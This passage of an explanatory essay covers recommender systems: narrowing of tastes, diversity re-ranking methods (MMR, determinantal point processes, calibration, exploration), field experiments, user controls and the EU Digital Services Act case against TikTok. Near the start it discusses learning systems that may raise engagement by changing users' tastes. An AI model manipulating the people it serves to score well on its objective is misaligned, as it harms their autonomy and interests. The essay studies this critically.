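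One possible remedy is to keep moving each learner to a different group of users, so that it doesn't benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple game but not in the simulated news service.

### Field evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments show that some behaviour and tastes persist after recommendations stop catering to them. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a large experiment that removed personalisation from some users' feeds. Those who had seen the most toxic posts then viewed 23 per cent fewer posts. They mainly shortened their visits and did not log in less often than others. Users who had seen the fewest toxic posts did not cut their use, even though their feeds changed more than those of users who had seen a moderate number.

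The heaviest viewers of toxic posts therefore seem to have kept a taste for them instead of adjusting to milder material. The experiment can't show whether the algorithm had created that taste or only served it. But it supports the other route that Krueger and colleagues describe, since a change in ranking altered which users generated the platform's traffic, whether or not anyone's tastes changed.

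Neither this experiment nor the one with bedtime reminders measured taste separately from behaviour. The experiment on X measured opinions and found small shifts, but its ranking may not have been using those shifts to raise engagement. The evidence that recommendations have lasting effects is therefore much stronger than the evidence that systems learn to change people because doing so raises engagement.

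### Two people who listen only to baroque music

Suppose Ruth and Daniel both listen only to baroque music. Ruth tried jazz, folk and hip-hop for years before settling on baroque, and can tell one harpsichordist from another. Daniel's streaming service started him on a baroque playlist when he was 15 and never offered him anything else. What they listen to now could be identical, and every measure of its variety would then give them the same score.

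If satisfaction is the only standard, variety has no value in itself, and neither listener has a problem as long as they enjoy what they hear. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) presents a model in which consuming a more diverse set of items does not always leave people better off. But Daniel may be missing music he would enjoy even more, and he can't report that loss if he is unaware of it.

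*Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* explains how this could happen to a whole audience. In Knight's model, people need to hear an unfamiliar style several times before they enjoy it, and they tire of it if they hear it too often. A service that tests a new style for a few weeks sees low engagement and drops it, as might have happened to hip-hop in 1978. It then repeats familiar music until listeners are bored. Its predictions can stay accurate throughout because it correctly predicts the boredom its own recommendations cause.

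Knight ran a thousand simulated trials and studied no actual listeners, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*. In the model, a moderate amount of error in the recommendations made listeners better off in the long run, because it introduced them to new styles and gave them a break from old favourites. Too much error made them worse off. The model shows that listeners can be highly satisfied today and still lose out over a lifetime, but not how often this happens.

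A second standard is whether people endorse their tastes on reflection. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished what people want from what they want to want. A lawyer who chose law to please her parents and wishes she had the courage to paint isn't living by desires she endorses. Someone who watches celebrity gossip every night and wishes they didn't care about it has a milder version of the same problem, as does a user who, on reflection, thinks their visits go on too long.

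Ruth passes this test easily. Daniel may pass it too, since he has no objection to liking baroque music, but he has never had anything to compare it with. Brown therefore adds self-understanding as a further part of authenticity. Recommendations can help with this, because an unexpected suggestion may lead a person to ask whether it suits them, especially if the service gives its reasons. An unexplained suggestion could mislead them about themselves.

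The clear difference between Ruth and Daniel is in the third standard, the range of options a person knows. Nobody has heard every kind of music, so a reasonable test is whether a person has had a fair chance to discover alternatives and could easily find more. Daniel has a search box, but he can't search for a genre whose name he has never heard.

### Adaptive preferences and paternalism

Philosophers have long debated whether satisfaction counts for less when people have adjusted their desires to a lack of options. Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference and contrasted it with a preference that comes from experience, which should survive when the missing options return. The fox's dislike is adaptive if it disappears once he can reach the grapes.

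The same test could apply to Daniel. If he hears a lot of other music and still prefers baroque, his taste no longer depends on ignorance. But his problem is closer to missing information than to sour grapes. The fox couldn't reach grapes it knew about, while Daniel could play any song in the catalogue but doesn't know what to look for.

The economist Amartya Sen used adaptation to argue against measuring welfare by satisfaction alone. People living in lasting poverty or under oppression may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so their contentment doesn't show that they have enough. Martha Nussbaum made a similar argument about women who had learned to accept unequal treatment. She proposed judging societies by a list of capabilities, things that people should be able to do and be, whether or not they choose to. The list includes being able to use one's imagination and to play.

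Both were writing about severe deprivation, and a person who has never heard of hip-hop is not oppressed. Their argument still shows that Daniel's contentment can't settle the question by itself. Anthony Cross makes a more modest complaint in the *Journal of Aesthetics and Art Criticism* that fits the case better. He argues that relying too heavily on recommendations can make people explore less, reduce their autonomy in matters of taste, and tie what they enjoy to the platform that supplies it.

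An obvious objection is that judging other people's tastes is paternalistic. Critics of narrow taste tend to have broad, educated tastes, and might worry less about someone who listens only to Bach than about someone who watches only wrestling. Daniel could also fairly ask why his enjoyment needs a justification when Ruth's doesn't.

The paternalism objection is a good one against overriding someone's choices, but it is much weaker against letting them know what else exists. Nussbaum's focus on capabilities leaves people free not to use them, so Daniel can hear some jazz and go back to Bach. A service that leaves him alone isn't neutral either, because it already selects which music he comes across. The objection becomes stronger again if a service keeps pushing jazz after Daniel has tried it and declined.

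A narrow taste seems to harm its owner when it leaves them bored or unhappy, when they would rather not have it, or when they have never had a fair chance to form another. Ruth's taste meets none of these conditions, while Daniel's meets the last. The harm to him may be small, and a few good suggestions could repair it.

### The loss of a shared culture

Ruth could be content and still have nothing to discuss with her neighbours, who each follow a different genre. If a shared culture is valuable, society has lost something even though none of them is worse off individually. But if everyone watches the same ten series, they have plenty to talk about, and some may never discover the films they would have loved most.

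Personalisation also affects how willing people are to talk about what they enjoy. In research summarised by Columbia Business School, keen fans who received personalised content felt less knowledgeable about the field and were less willing to join conversations about it, while casual users became more willing. A service could therefore draw newcomers into a shared culture while discouraging the fans who know most about it.

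It is harder to say how much shared culture a service should provide. *A Public Service Media Perspective on the Algorithmic Amplification of Cultural Content* notes that many studies show recommenders favouring some genres and creators over others without explaining what an appropriate selection would look like. Satisfaction surveys can't settle this, because each person can report only on their own enjoyment. A public broadcaster might reasonably show everyone the same drama to encourage a national conversation, even if a personalised page would please each viewer slightly more.

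## Widening recommendations by design

A system that scores each title separately can give a page of ten comedies to a viewer who wants a comedy on 60 per cent of evenings and a documentary on the rest. Designers can prevent this by choosing the page as a whole, usually in the re-ranking stage, after the ranking model has scored the candidates. But re-ranking only makes better use of the data the system already has about her. To discover interests it has missed, the system has to explore by recommending some titles that it can't yet predict whether she will like.

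### Penalising similarity

Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, wanted to stop search engines from filling their results with documents that repeat one another. Their method, maximal marginal relevance, builds a list one item at a time. At each step it adds the item *i* with the highest value of

$$\lambda\,\text{rel}(i) - (1-\lambda)\max_{j\in S}\,\text{sim}(i,j)$$

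Here rel(*i*) is the relevance of item *i*, *S* is the set of items already on the list, and sim(*i*, *j*) is the similarity of items *i* and *j*. Setting λ to 1 gives an ordinary ranking, and lower values give more weight to novelty.

In the comedy example, every comedy scores 0.3 and every documentary 0.2. Suppose two titles of the same genre have a similarity of 0.8, titles of different genres have a similarity of zero, and λ is 0.7. A comedy comes first. A second comedy would then score 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.8, or −0.03, while a documentary would score 0.14, so a documentary comes second. After that, every remaining title has the same penalty because it resembles something on the list, so comedies fill the other places and the page ends up with nine comedies and one documentary. Lowering λ doesn't change this, because the penalty depends only on the single most similar title already on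 the list.

A determinantal point process takes account of all the similarities in a list at once. Physicists first used this probability model for particles that repel one another. It gives a list *Y* a probability proportional to a determinant:

$$P(Y) \propto \det(L_Y), \qquad L_{ij} = r_i\, r_j\, s_{ij}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of item *i* and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of items *i* and *j*. In geometric terms, each item is an arrow whose length is its score, and similar items point in similar directions. The determinant is the square of the volume that the arrows span, so long arrows pointing in different directions do best. For two items it equals $r_1^2 r_2^2(1-s_{12}^2)$. Two comedies get 0.0029 and a comedy with a documentary gets 0.0036, so the mixed pair is more likely.

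Finding the best list exactly takes too long, so software usually adds one item at a time. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2017), in *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity*, found a way to do this in under two milliseconds for 99 per cent of requests. They also added a setting for the balance between relevance and variety. In a four-week test on a film service, users who saw eight films chosen by the determinantal method watched for 1.52 per cent longer than users who saw the eight highest-scoring films. With maximal marginal relevance, the gain was 0.86 per cent. Some variety therefore increased viewing time, though the researchers did not report whether people watched a wider range of films.

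### Matching the mix to the viewer

Neither method aims for the viewer's own 60/40 split. With the similarities above, the determinantal method also gives nine comedies and one documentary, and if its designer turns the weight on variety up far enough, it gives five of each. Steck (2018), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, proposed a method that targets the split directly. Steck, a researcher at Netflix, compares $p_g$, the share of genre *g* in what the person has watched, with $q_g$, its share of the recommended list. The penalty for a mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another:

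$$C = \sum_g p_g \ln\frac{p_g}{\tilde q_g}, \qquad \tilde q_g = 0.99\,q_g + 0.01\,p_g$$

The small adjustment to $q_g$ keeps the penalty finite when a genre is missing. For a page of ten comedies, the adjusted shares are 0.996 and 0.004, so the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.996) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.004), or about 1.54.

| Page | Divergence | Chance that a title appeals on a comedy evening | Chance on a documentary evening |
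|---|---|---|---|
| Ten comedies | 1.54 | over 99% | 0% |
| Nine comedies, one documentary | 0.30 | over 99% | 50% |
| Seven comedies, three documentaries | 0.02 | 99% | 88% |
| Six comedies, four documentaries | 0 | 98% | 94% |
| Five of each | 0.02 | 97% | 97% |

The page of six comedies and four documentaries has something for the viewer on nearly every evening of either kind.

The software then chooses the list *I* that maximises

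$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{i\in I} s_i - \lambda\, C$$

where $s_i$ is the ranking model's score for title *i*. In this formula a higher λ means more calibration. At 0.5, the best page for our viewer has eight comedies and two documentaries, because the last steps towards a perfect match lose more in predicted plays than they save in divergence. To get six and four, λ has to be above about 0.82.

Steck used 0.99 for most of his tests, on ratings from MovieLens. Among the tenth of users with the least calibrated recommendations, documentaries made up about 3 per cent of what people had watched and almost none of the top 50 recommendations. Calibration restored them, but it also made the lists worse at predicting films that Steck had held back from each person's history. With 50 recommendations, the accuracy score fell from 0.464 to 0.417, but with ten it fell by more than half, from 0.209 to 0.090.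 These drops probably overstate how much worse the recommendations became for users, because a film counted as a success only if the person had already found and liked it.

Real films also differ in appeal, which gives minority interests some protection even without calibration. In the MovieLens data, the top film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be played as the tenth. For someone who splits their viewing 60/40 between comedies and documentaries, the top documentary would therefore rank above the tenth comedy, but at 70/30 it would rank below because the preference for comedy outweighs the difference in appeal.

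Whether the page should copy the viewer's proportions depends on how much each extra title adds for her. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) considers a user who can watch only one film. If the values of films in the right genre follow an exponential distribution, with many modest films and a few excellent ones, the best list matches the user's proportions exactly. Under this assumption, the *n*th film of a genre raises the expected value of the best one by 1/*n* of an average film's value. Successive comedies are then worth 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.1 to the viewer, and successive documentaries 0.4, 0.2, 0.13 and 0.1. These are the ten largest gains, so the best page has six comedies and four documentaries. If each title instead has an even chance of appealing, as in the table, five of each gives her something she wants to watch on 96.9 per cent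 of evenings, compared with 96.6 per cent for six and four. Calibration is a good rule of thumb, but the exact proportions matter much less than having several titles of each kind.

### When past tastes are the wrong target

A perfectly calibrated page contains only genres the person has already watched, so it can't introduce new ones. Steck warned that it may keep people in their own filter bubble, and suggested mixing the target with a second set of shares that includes every genre:

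$$\bar p_g = \beta\, p^0_g + (1-\beta)\, p_g$$

Suppose a service has five genres, $p^0_g$ gives each of them 20 per cent, and β is 0.2. The viewer's target becomes 52 per cent comedy, 36 per cent documentary and 4 per cent for each of the other three. Of 50 recommended titles, two would come from each genre she has never tried.

The average of past behaviour can also be wrong for a particular moment. Spotify's home page recommends both music and podcasts, and people's appetite for each changes with the time of day, the day of the week and the device. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that replaces the fixed target with a neural network, which predicts the mix people will respond to in that context. In an A/B test against Steck's method with 90 days of history, the share of displayed recommendations that led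 to a stream rose by 3.9 per cent overall and by 36.6 per cent for podcasts. Total listening time rose by 1.3 per cent. Spotify adopted the system in March 2025.

These figures show better timing rather than more variety. If a service could detect which genre our viewer wanted each evening, it could fill the page with comedies one evening and documentaries the next. Each page would have an entropy of zero, but she would see both genres over the week and always find what she wanted. An auditor who looked at only one page would wrongly conclude that the service had narrowed her choices.

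### Exploration and its costs

Re-ranking can't rescue a genre that the system has wrongly written off. The simplest remedy is to show something at random on a small share of occasions. This treats a genre that has failed a thousand times the same as one that has failed once. Upper confidence bound methods instead add a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate. In a common version, after *t* recommendations in total, the score of a genre is

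$$\frac{\text{plays}}{\text{showings}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{\text{showings}}}$$

Suppose the system has shown a viewer 100 comedies, of which she played half, and one documentary, which she ignored. Comedies score 0.50 + 0.30, or 0.80, and documentaries score 0 + 3.04. The system will therefore keep showing her documentaries until she has ignored 14 more. Thompson sampling would have about a one in four chance of showing a documentary next, so it would probably give up on them more gradually and annoy her less.

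All three methods give up some plays now to learn something useful later. Suppose a service tries ten new films on 100 people each, in place of an established film that 30 per cent of them would have played. If 10 per cent play nine of the new films and 40 per cent play the tenth, the service loses 170 plays during the trials. If it then recommends the tenth film to 10,000 similar people, it gains 1,000 plays. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) reports this pattern on a platform with billions of users. Exploration lowered engagement in the short term but increased the number of items the system could recommend with confidence, and the researchers link this increase to a better long-term experience for users. An ordinary A/B test tends to miss the benefit, because what the system learns from the group shown the new items also improves recommendations for everyone else.

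A two-month production test supports the idea that a larger pool of new material helps. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) reports that viewers given a smaller pool of new and little-seen posts engaged less with such posts. Brief views hardly changed, while the number of posts watched to the end fell most. This may be because a smaller pool makes a very good match harder to find, though people may also have switched to other content.

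Exploration can also affect what people make. Chan's *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production* describes an experiment on one of the world's largest video-sharing platforms, in which recommending less popular creators cut watching time by 1.34 per cent but raised uploads by 2.71 per cent. A platform that looked only at viewers would have dropped the change. Whether it was worth keeping depends on the quality of the extra videos.

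Trying things at random is usually wasteful. Spotify explores on 1.5 per cent of occasions, and Feijer and colleagues found that mixes close to a person's usual one gave the system more information than mixes chosen uniformly, which people mostly ignored. But exploring close to known interests is less likely to find a distant one. Exploration also doesn't always find something people are glad to have. The bedtime reminders that Luo and colleagues studied were a form of forced exploration, and the system apparently used what it learned to keep people watching later.

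### Field tests of added variety

The pass Culture is a French government scheme that gives people aged 15 to 20 credit to spend on books, cinema tickets, concerts and other culture through an app. It aims to broaden their habits, but museums, theatre and dance still make up a very small share of bookings. Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025), in *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*, tried to change this in a ten-day test on about 400,000 users. Their software took the 1,000 items that best matched each user and drew a varied set of 60 from them. One version favoured the closest of these matches, and a second selected only for variety. The researchers scored each recommendation out of 6.5 for novelty, with points for a category, type of venue or genre that the user had not tried before.

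| System | Click rate | Novelty of recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Existing recommender | 0.54% | 3.13 |
| Varied, favouring close matches | 0.34% | 3.51 |
| Varied, ignoring closeness | 0.29% | 3.59 |

The first varied system made recommendations 12 per cent more novel but cut clicks by 37 per cent. If the items people clicked were about as novel as the rest of the page, the total novelty of what they clicked fell by nearly 30 per cent. Dropping the personal scores as well made this worse, cutting a further seventh of the clicks while raising novelty by only 2 per cent.

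This looks like the opposite of the result on the film service, but the two designs differed. Chen, Zhang and Zhou tuned the balance between relevance and variety and picked the highest-scoring list they could find. Ibrahim and colleagues drew lists partly at random so that users would see new suggestions whenever they refreshed the page. They had not yet tuned the balance and plan to give relevance more weight.

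Showing people more variety doesn't guarantee that they will consume more of it. Chen, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Effects of Diversity in Algorithmic Recommendations on Digital Content Consumption*, an experiment with videos on a global music-streaming service. They randomly assigned users to the standard recommender or to a version that showed more diverse videos. On average, users given the more diverse recommendations did not watch a wider range, and they clicked on videos on slightly fewer days. Among active users, however, each 1 per cent increase in the diversity of recommendations raised the diversity of what they watched by 0.55 per cent, without reducing how much they watched.

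The researchers link the difference to accuracy. The service has enough data on active users to find unfamiliar videos they will like, but its unfamiliar picks for occasional users are closer to random. If the people with the narrowest habits also tend to use the service least, added variety may help them less than hoped.

### Nudging YouTube towards the news

The most encouraging field test changed the data that a recommender learns from and left its software unchanged. In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (2024), Yu, Haroon and colleagues used 8,600 automated accounts that replayed the viewing histories of 215 people. Playing one extra video from a news channel on these accounts raised the share of news in YouTube's recommendations to about 1.3 times its previous level, and playing 20 raised it to 2.9 times.

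The researchers then recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users in the United States, who installed a browser extension for four weeks. After a week of observation, one group's extension played a news video in a hidden tab every ten minutes for two weeks. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning channel, two from centrist channels and one from a right-leaning channel. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, and a third saw no change. The main analysis covers the 1,188 people who stayed active enough to measure.

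| Group | News in recommendations, before and during | News in viewing, before and during |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden news videos | 7.9% to 16.4% | 4.5% to 18.7% |
| Banner | 8.9% to 7.7% | 4.2% to 4.3% |
| No change | 8.3% to 7.7% | 4.2% to 3.6% |

In the week after the extension stopped playing videos, news still made up 19 per cent of the first group's recommendations and 8.7 per cent of its viewing. This group spent no less time on YouTube than the control group and used it on slightly more days. The banner failed, perhaps because most participants already agreed that news was important.

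Political recommendations also became more balanced. The average slant of what YouTube recommended to very conservative users, where positive numbers lean right, fell from 0.35 before the experiment to 0.24 afterwards. But people kept choosing videos closer to their own politics than the recommendations were. The average slant of what these users watched was still 0.46 afterwards, down from 0.59. The extra news had no detectable effect on political participation, the accuracy of people's beliefs or their feelings about the other party, which is unsurprising after two weeks.

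Adding variety lost the pass Culture over a third of its clicks, but this nudge caused no such loss. One likely reason is that YouTube still chose which news to recommend. The hidden videos made it appear that the person liked news in general, and the recommender then selected the news that fitted them best. Even when such a nudge succeeds, personalisation remains in place, so people still have some room to avoid views they dislike. The participants were willing to install tracking software, and 60 per cent of them were Democrats, so other users might respond differently.

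### Which variety counts

Every method here needs a definition of similarity, and software can satisfy that definition without giving people anything new. A manga, its film adaptation and an exhibition about it belong to three different categories, so a teenager's page showing all three would score highly for novelty. Comparing their descriptions would show that they are nearly the same. But software that compares only synopses may rate ten crime dramas as varied because their plots are very different.

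Political variety can go wrong in a more harmful way if a rule counts only which side a post comes from, because a careful argument and an insult then count equally towards balance. If the system then picks the opposing posts that get the most engagement, people may see their opponents at their worst. On Twitter, Milli and colleagues found that engagement ranking left readers feeling colder towards the other side. The YouTube experiment avoided this risk by using 39 news organisations that the news-rating company Ad Fontes Media judged reliable and not strongly partisan.

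Somebody has to make that kind of choice, however. Steck's method takes its target from the user's own past. A later survey with the same title, *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), describes a proposal in which experts set a target for the whole system and the software blends it with each user's interests. The pass Culture's scores reflect the aims of a ministry that wants teenagers to visit more museums. Yu and colleagues compare a purely engaging feed to ice cream for breakfast, and argue that promoting reliable news is uncontroversial as long as platforms don't ban or demote anything else. But a page has a limited number of places, so promoting one video demotes another, whose maker may well object.

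The case for intervening is strongest when the designer can show that it gives users something they already want. Our viewer wants documentaries on two evenings out of five, so a calibrated page serves her by her own standards. The case is weaker when the aim is to develop a taste she has never shown. Carbonell and Goldstein's simple answer in 1998 was to let each user set λ.

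## User controls and legal duties

Carbonell and Goldstein suggested letting users set the balance between relevance and variety. Few services do this, but many let users correct what the system has learned. Some governments now require such controls, and the European Union also requires the largest platforms to look for harm that their recommendations may cause.

### What each control does to the learned profile

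The simplest control is a button on a single item. Meta's *Finding and Sharing Reels on Facebook Just Got Easier and More Fun* (2025) tells users that the recommendation engine will respond if they tap "Not Interested" on a reel. The effect may be brief. According to Social Media Today, Meta said in 2023 that its Show More and Show Less buttons "temporarily" raise or lower the ranking score of a reel and others like it.

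Topic settings apply to a whole subject. Facebook lists the interests it has inferred from a person's behaviour and lets them delete topics or add new ones. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that added topics get extra weight for a limited period. TikTok offers a topic menu and keyword filters, but says its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely.

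A reset clears what the system has learned. On Instagram, people can keep the accounts they follow when they reset, and the system starts learning again from what they do next. A feed without profiling may leave the profile intact but doesn't use it. For example, Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* describes an option that shows only reels from accounts the user follows, newest first.

These controls can have very different results in the same situation. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) imagines somebody whose friend is being tested for a serious illness. For two weeks she watches everything she can find about it. Then the friend gets good news and she loses interest, but her feed keeps showing her videos about the illness. Suppose the service had shown her 80 of these videos and she had played 60. The formula used earlier, (1 + plays)/(2 + showings),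 puts the subject's appeal at 61/82, or 0.74.

| What she does | Score straight away | Score a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Taps "not interested", which counts as one ignored video | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Taps "show less", which halves the score for two weeks | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Resets everything | 0.50 | Depends on what she watches next |
| Removes the topic until further notice | Not shown | Not shown |
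| Switches to a feed of followed accounts | Not used | 0.74 if she switches back |

The later scores assume that she sees no more of these videos. Real systems are more complicated, and companies rarely publish how much weight they give a tap. But the example shows why a button can seem broken when it is working as designed. It also shows the drawback of a reset, which erases what the system has learned about her love of jazz as well as about the illness.

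### Instructions in users' own words

On 13 October 2026 Meta announced that Facebook users could describe in their own words what they wanted to see. A language model interprets the request, and recommendations can change within the same session. According to *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом* (Сизов, 2026), the feature, Your Algorithm, started on Instagram, for Reels in December 2025 and for Feed and Explore in June 2026. Facebook may also ask people what they liked or disliked about a post. On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, users can address the algorithm in a public post.

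Written requests can combine preferences that would be hard to express through a menu, as in Trattner's example, "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos". However, Meta says it combines these requests with its existing signals, so a request influences the ranking without overriding it.

*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system of the same name that builds feeds from users' instructions. The team built it at Princeton University for Bluesky, a social network that lets outside software supply feeds. The user describes a feed, and a language model suggests sources and a list of things to include or limit, all of which the user can edit. The model then scores each post from 0 to 10 against those instructions. The software drops posts that score zero and orders the rest by relevance, recency and popularity, weighted as the user chooses.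 It doesn't learn from the user's own clicks.

Bonsai is designed to follow its users' instructions, but it sometimes misinterprets them. In the summer of 2025, fifteen people, all but one of them academics, used it for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Human reviewers checked posts from 14 of the feeds against the users' instructions. They judged 70 per cent of the posts relevant, 16 per cent irrelevant, and 7 per cent to be posts that the instructions should have kept out.

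Several participants discovered posts and newspapers they would not otherwise have come across. One was relieved that liking a post no longer affected what they saw next. But people also used the instructions to narrow their feeds. Fifteen of the 36 feeds had instructions to remove or reduce certain content, such as politics or anything about the United States, and one participant asked for no conservative outlets. Another said that ordinary feeds create an echo chamber too, but that it "just feels bad to explicitly write these rules".

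Bonsai therefore reduces the narrowing that an algorithm causes without the user's knowledge, but it makes deliberate selective exposure easier. It doesn't help much with interests people have never had a chance to form. Daniel, who has heard only baroque music, could ask for "something different", but the software would still determine what counted as different.

### How much effort people will make

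Controls only help people who use them. Of the 15 Bonsai users, four worked hard on their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five made a few edits and stopped once the feed was good enough. The other six were disappointed with their first feed, and either gave up on it or had more success with a new one. One participant said the tool both saved and took up time. All 15 were interested enough to volunteer for a study of custom feeds, so most people would probably put less effort into their feeds.

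Figures on everyday use of these controls are scarce. In the experiment on X, about a quarter of participants already used the newest-first feed, but the participants were active users who had agreed to join a study. TikTok counts how many people in the EU use some of its tools, but Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that this measures adoption, not whether the tools change what people see.

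### When an instruction conflicts with later behaviour

Trattner argues that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the person deliberately changes it. If the woman in his example removes the illness from her interests and reads one article about it a week later, the system should keep to her instruction rather than treat the article as evidence that she has changed her mind. He also wants platforms to let people suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest, and to explain what they will recommend instead. After a softer request to "show less", a platform could still adapt to the person's behaviour, as long as it made that clear.

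His main reason is that people's behaviour alone doesn't show their motives. They may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them, or because they are checking whether it is true. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, an instruction usually comes from the reflective self, while a late-night click may come from the impulsive one. Letting the click cancel the instruction can therefore let the impulsive self overrule the reflective one.

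The counterargument is that people misjudge what they will enjoy, and their interests change faster than they update their settings. This objection is stronger for requests to see more of something. If somebody asks for opera and skips the first thirty clips, continuing to show opera serves no purpose. The objection is weaker for exclusions, because wrongly hiding a subject does little harm if the person can still search for it and easily remove the exclusion. Trattner's rule fits exclusions well, but a system could reasonably give an added interest less weight if the person keeps ignoring it.

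In practice, designers often settle the conflict by choosing a weight. The news recommender that Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, tested gives each article a score of

$$s = \lambda\, s_r + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\text{Sim}(u_t,a_t)+\text{Sim}(u_s,a_s)}{2}$$

Here $s_r$ is the predicted chance that the reader will vote for the article, learned from earlier votes. The other terms measure how well the article matches the reader's declared interests ($u_t$ and $a_t$) and political positions ($u_s$ and $a_s$). The researchers set λ at 0.4. If one article has a predicted chance of 0.9 and an average match of 0.2, and another has a chance of 0.5 and a match of 0.8, the first scores 0.48 and the second 0.68. The article closer to the reader's declared preferences therefore ranks higher. If λ were above 0.6, the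 article favoured by past behaviour would rank higher, although the reader would see the same controls.

Trattner would like auditors to test whether controls work as promised over time. They would check whether an excluded topic comes back early, and compare the effect of "show less" with a suitable baseline, since disaster videos, for example, become rarer anyway once a disaster leaves the news. He accepts that such tests wouldn't show whether resets reduce polarisation or improve mental health.

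### Sliders for political news

Liu and colleagues ran their experiment in late 2021 with 102 American voters. Each person voted for or against 30 political articles in a session of about an hour. Half of them could only vote. The other half could also adjust sliders, which showed the political stance and amount of news the system had chosen for them on each of 11 topics, such as taxes and immigration. The system took them to the sliders after every five articles, which avoided the problem of people never opening the settings.

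The researchers scored how extreme the top 200 recommendations were, from 0 (all from centrist sources) to 2 (all from the far left or right of the scale). The table shows how the score changed over the session.

| Recommendations at the start | Sliders and votes | Votes only |
|---|---|---|
| Least extreme third | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| Middle third | −0.43 | −0.12 |
| Most extreme third | −0.40 | −0.01 |
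| Everyone | −0.20 | −0.08 |

People with sliders moved the system further, in both directions. Many who started with very partisan news moved towards the centre, while those who started near the centre moved slightly away from it. The differences between the two groups are only suggestive, because the samples were small and none of the differences is significant after correcting for the four hypotheses tested on each measure.

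The sliders didn't preserve variety. The entropy of political positions, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.17 for people with sliders and 0.16 for those without them. Less extreme news can also be less diverse. A feed split between the far left and the far right scores 2 for extremeness, while a feed drawn entirely from centrist sources scores 0 but contains only one political position.

Knowing that recommendations have narrowed seems to be a separate benefit. People who could only vote thought they had seen diverse news, but many became less sure after the researchers showed them a chart of its political stance. People with sliders felt they had learned more about how recommenders work, but enjoyed the articles less. The experiment measured recommendations and votes over one hour, so it can't show whether anyone's reading habits or opinions changed afterwards.

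### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since 2023. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and how users can influence them. If a feed can be ordered in several ways, users must be able to switch between them directly from the feed. Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour.

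These articles address different complaints. Explaining the parameters makes the filtering less hidden, which answers part of Pariser's objection, but leaves the feed as narrow as before. An option without profiling removes personalised narrowing for those who choose it, though the replacement feed may be no more varied. A list of the most popular items will probably concentrate attention on the hits, as Zielnicki and colleagues estimated for Netflix. These duties do not apply to Netflix, because they cover platforms that distribute their users' material, not services that license their own catalogues.

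Neither article requires a reset. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors do recommend complete and permanent resets, and feedback buttons with quick and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when it assesses whether platforms comply with their duties to children.

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to mental health, elections and fundamental rights, and to consider how their recommenders contribute. Platforms must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. These duties apply whether or not users change any settings. A narrow feed is not a breach in itself. For example, a feed made up entirely of harmless cookery videos gives the user less variety but hardly poses a systemic risk.

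### The case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached Articles 34 and 35. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos concern subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. If someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest", according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

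The European Commission's "rabbit hole" case against TikTok is mainly about repetition and doesn't depend on the videos becoming more extreme. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. Watching hundreds of "what I eat in a day" videos might do harm even if watching one doesn't. Investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design.

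TikTok already tries to break up such sequences with a form of diversification it calls dispersion, which avoids recommending similar videos in a row. The Commission found this ineffective. It also found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. Bonsai users had the same complaint about Twitter and Bluesky.

Isola identifies a gap in TikTok's 2025 risk report. The company gave several kinds of harmful use a single combined risk rating, which was medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Part of its evidence was the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so removals can't show whether dispersion works. The report also doesn't state how much repetition TikTok allows. For example, a rule against showing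 two similar videos in a row would still allow 100 weight-loss videos in a feed of 200.

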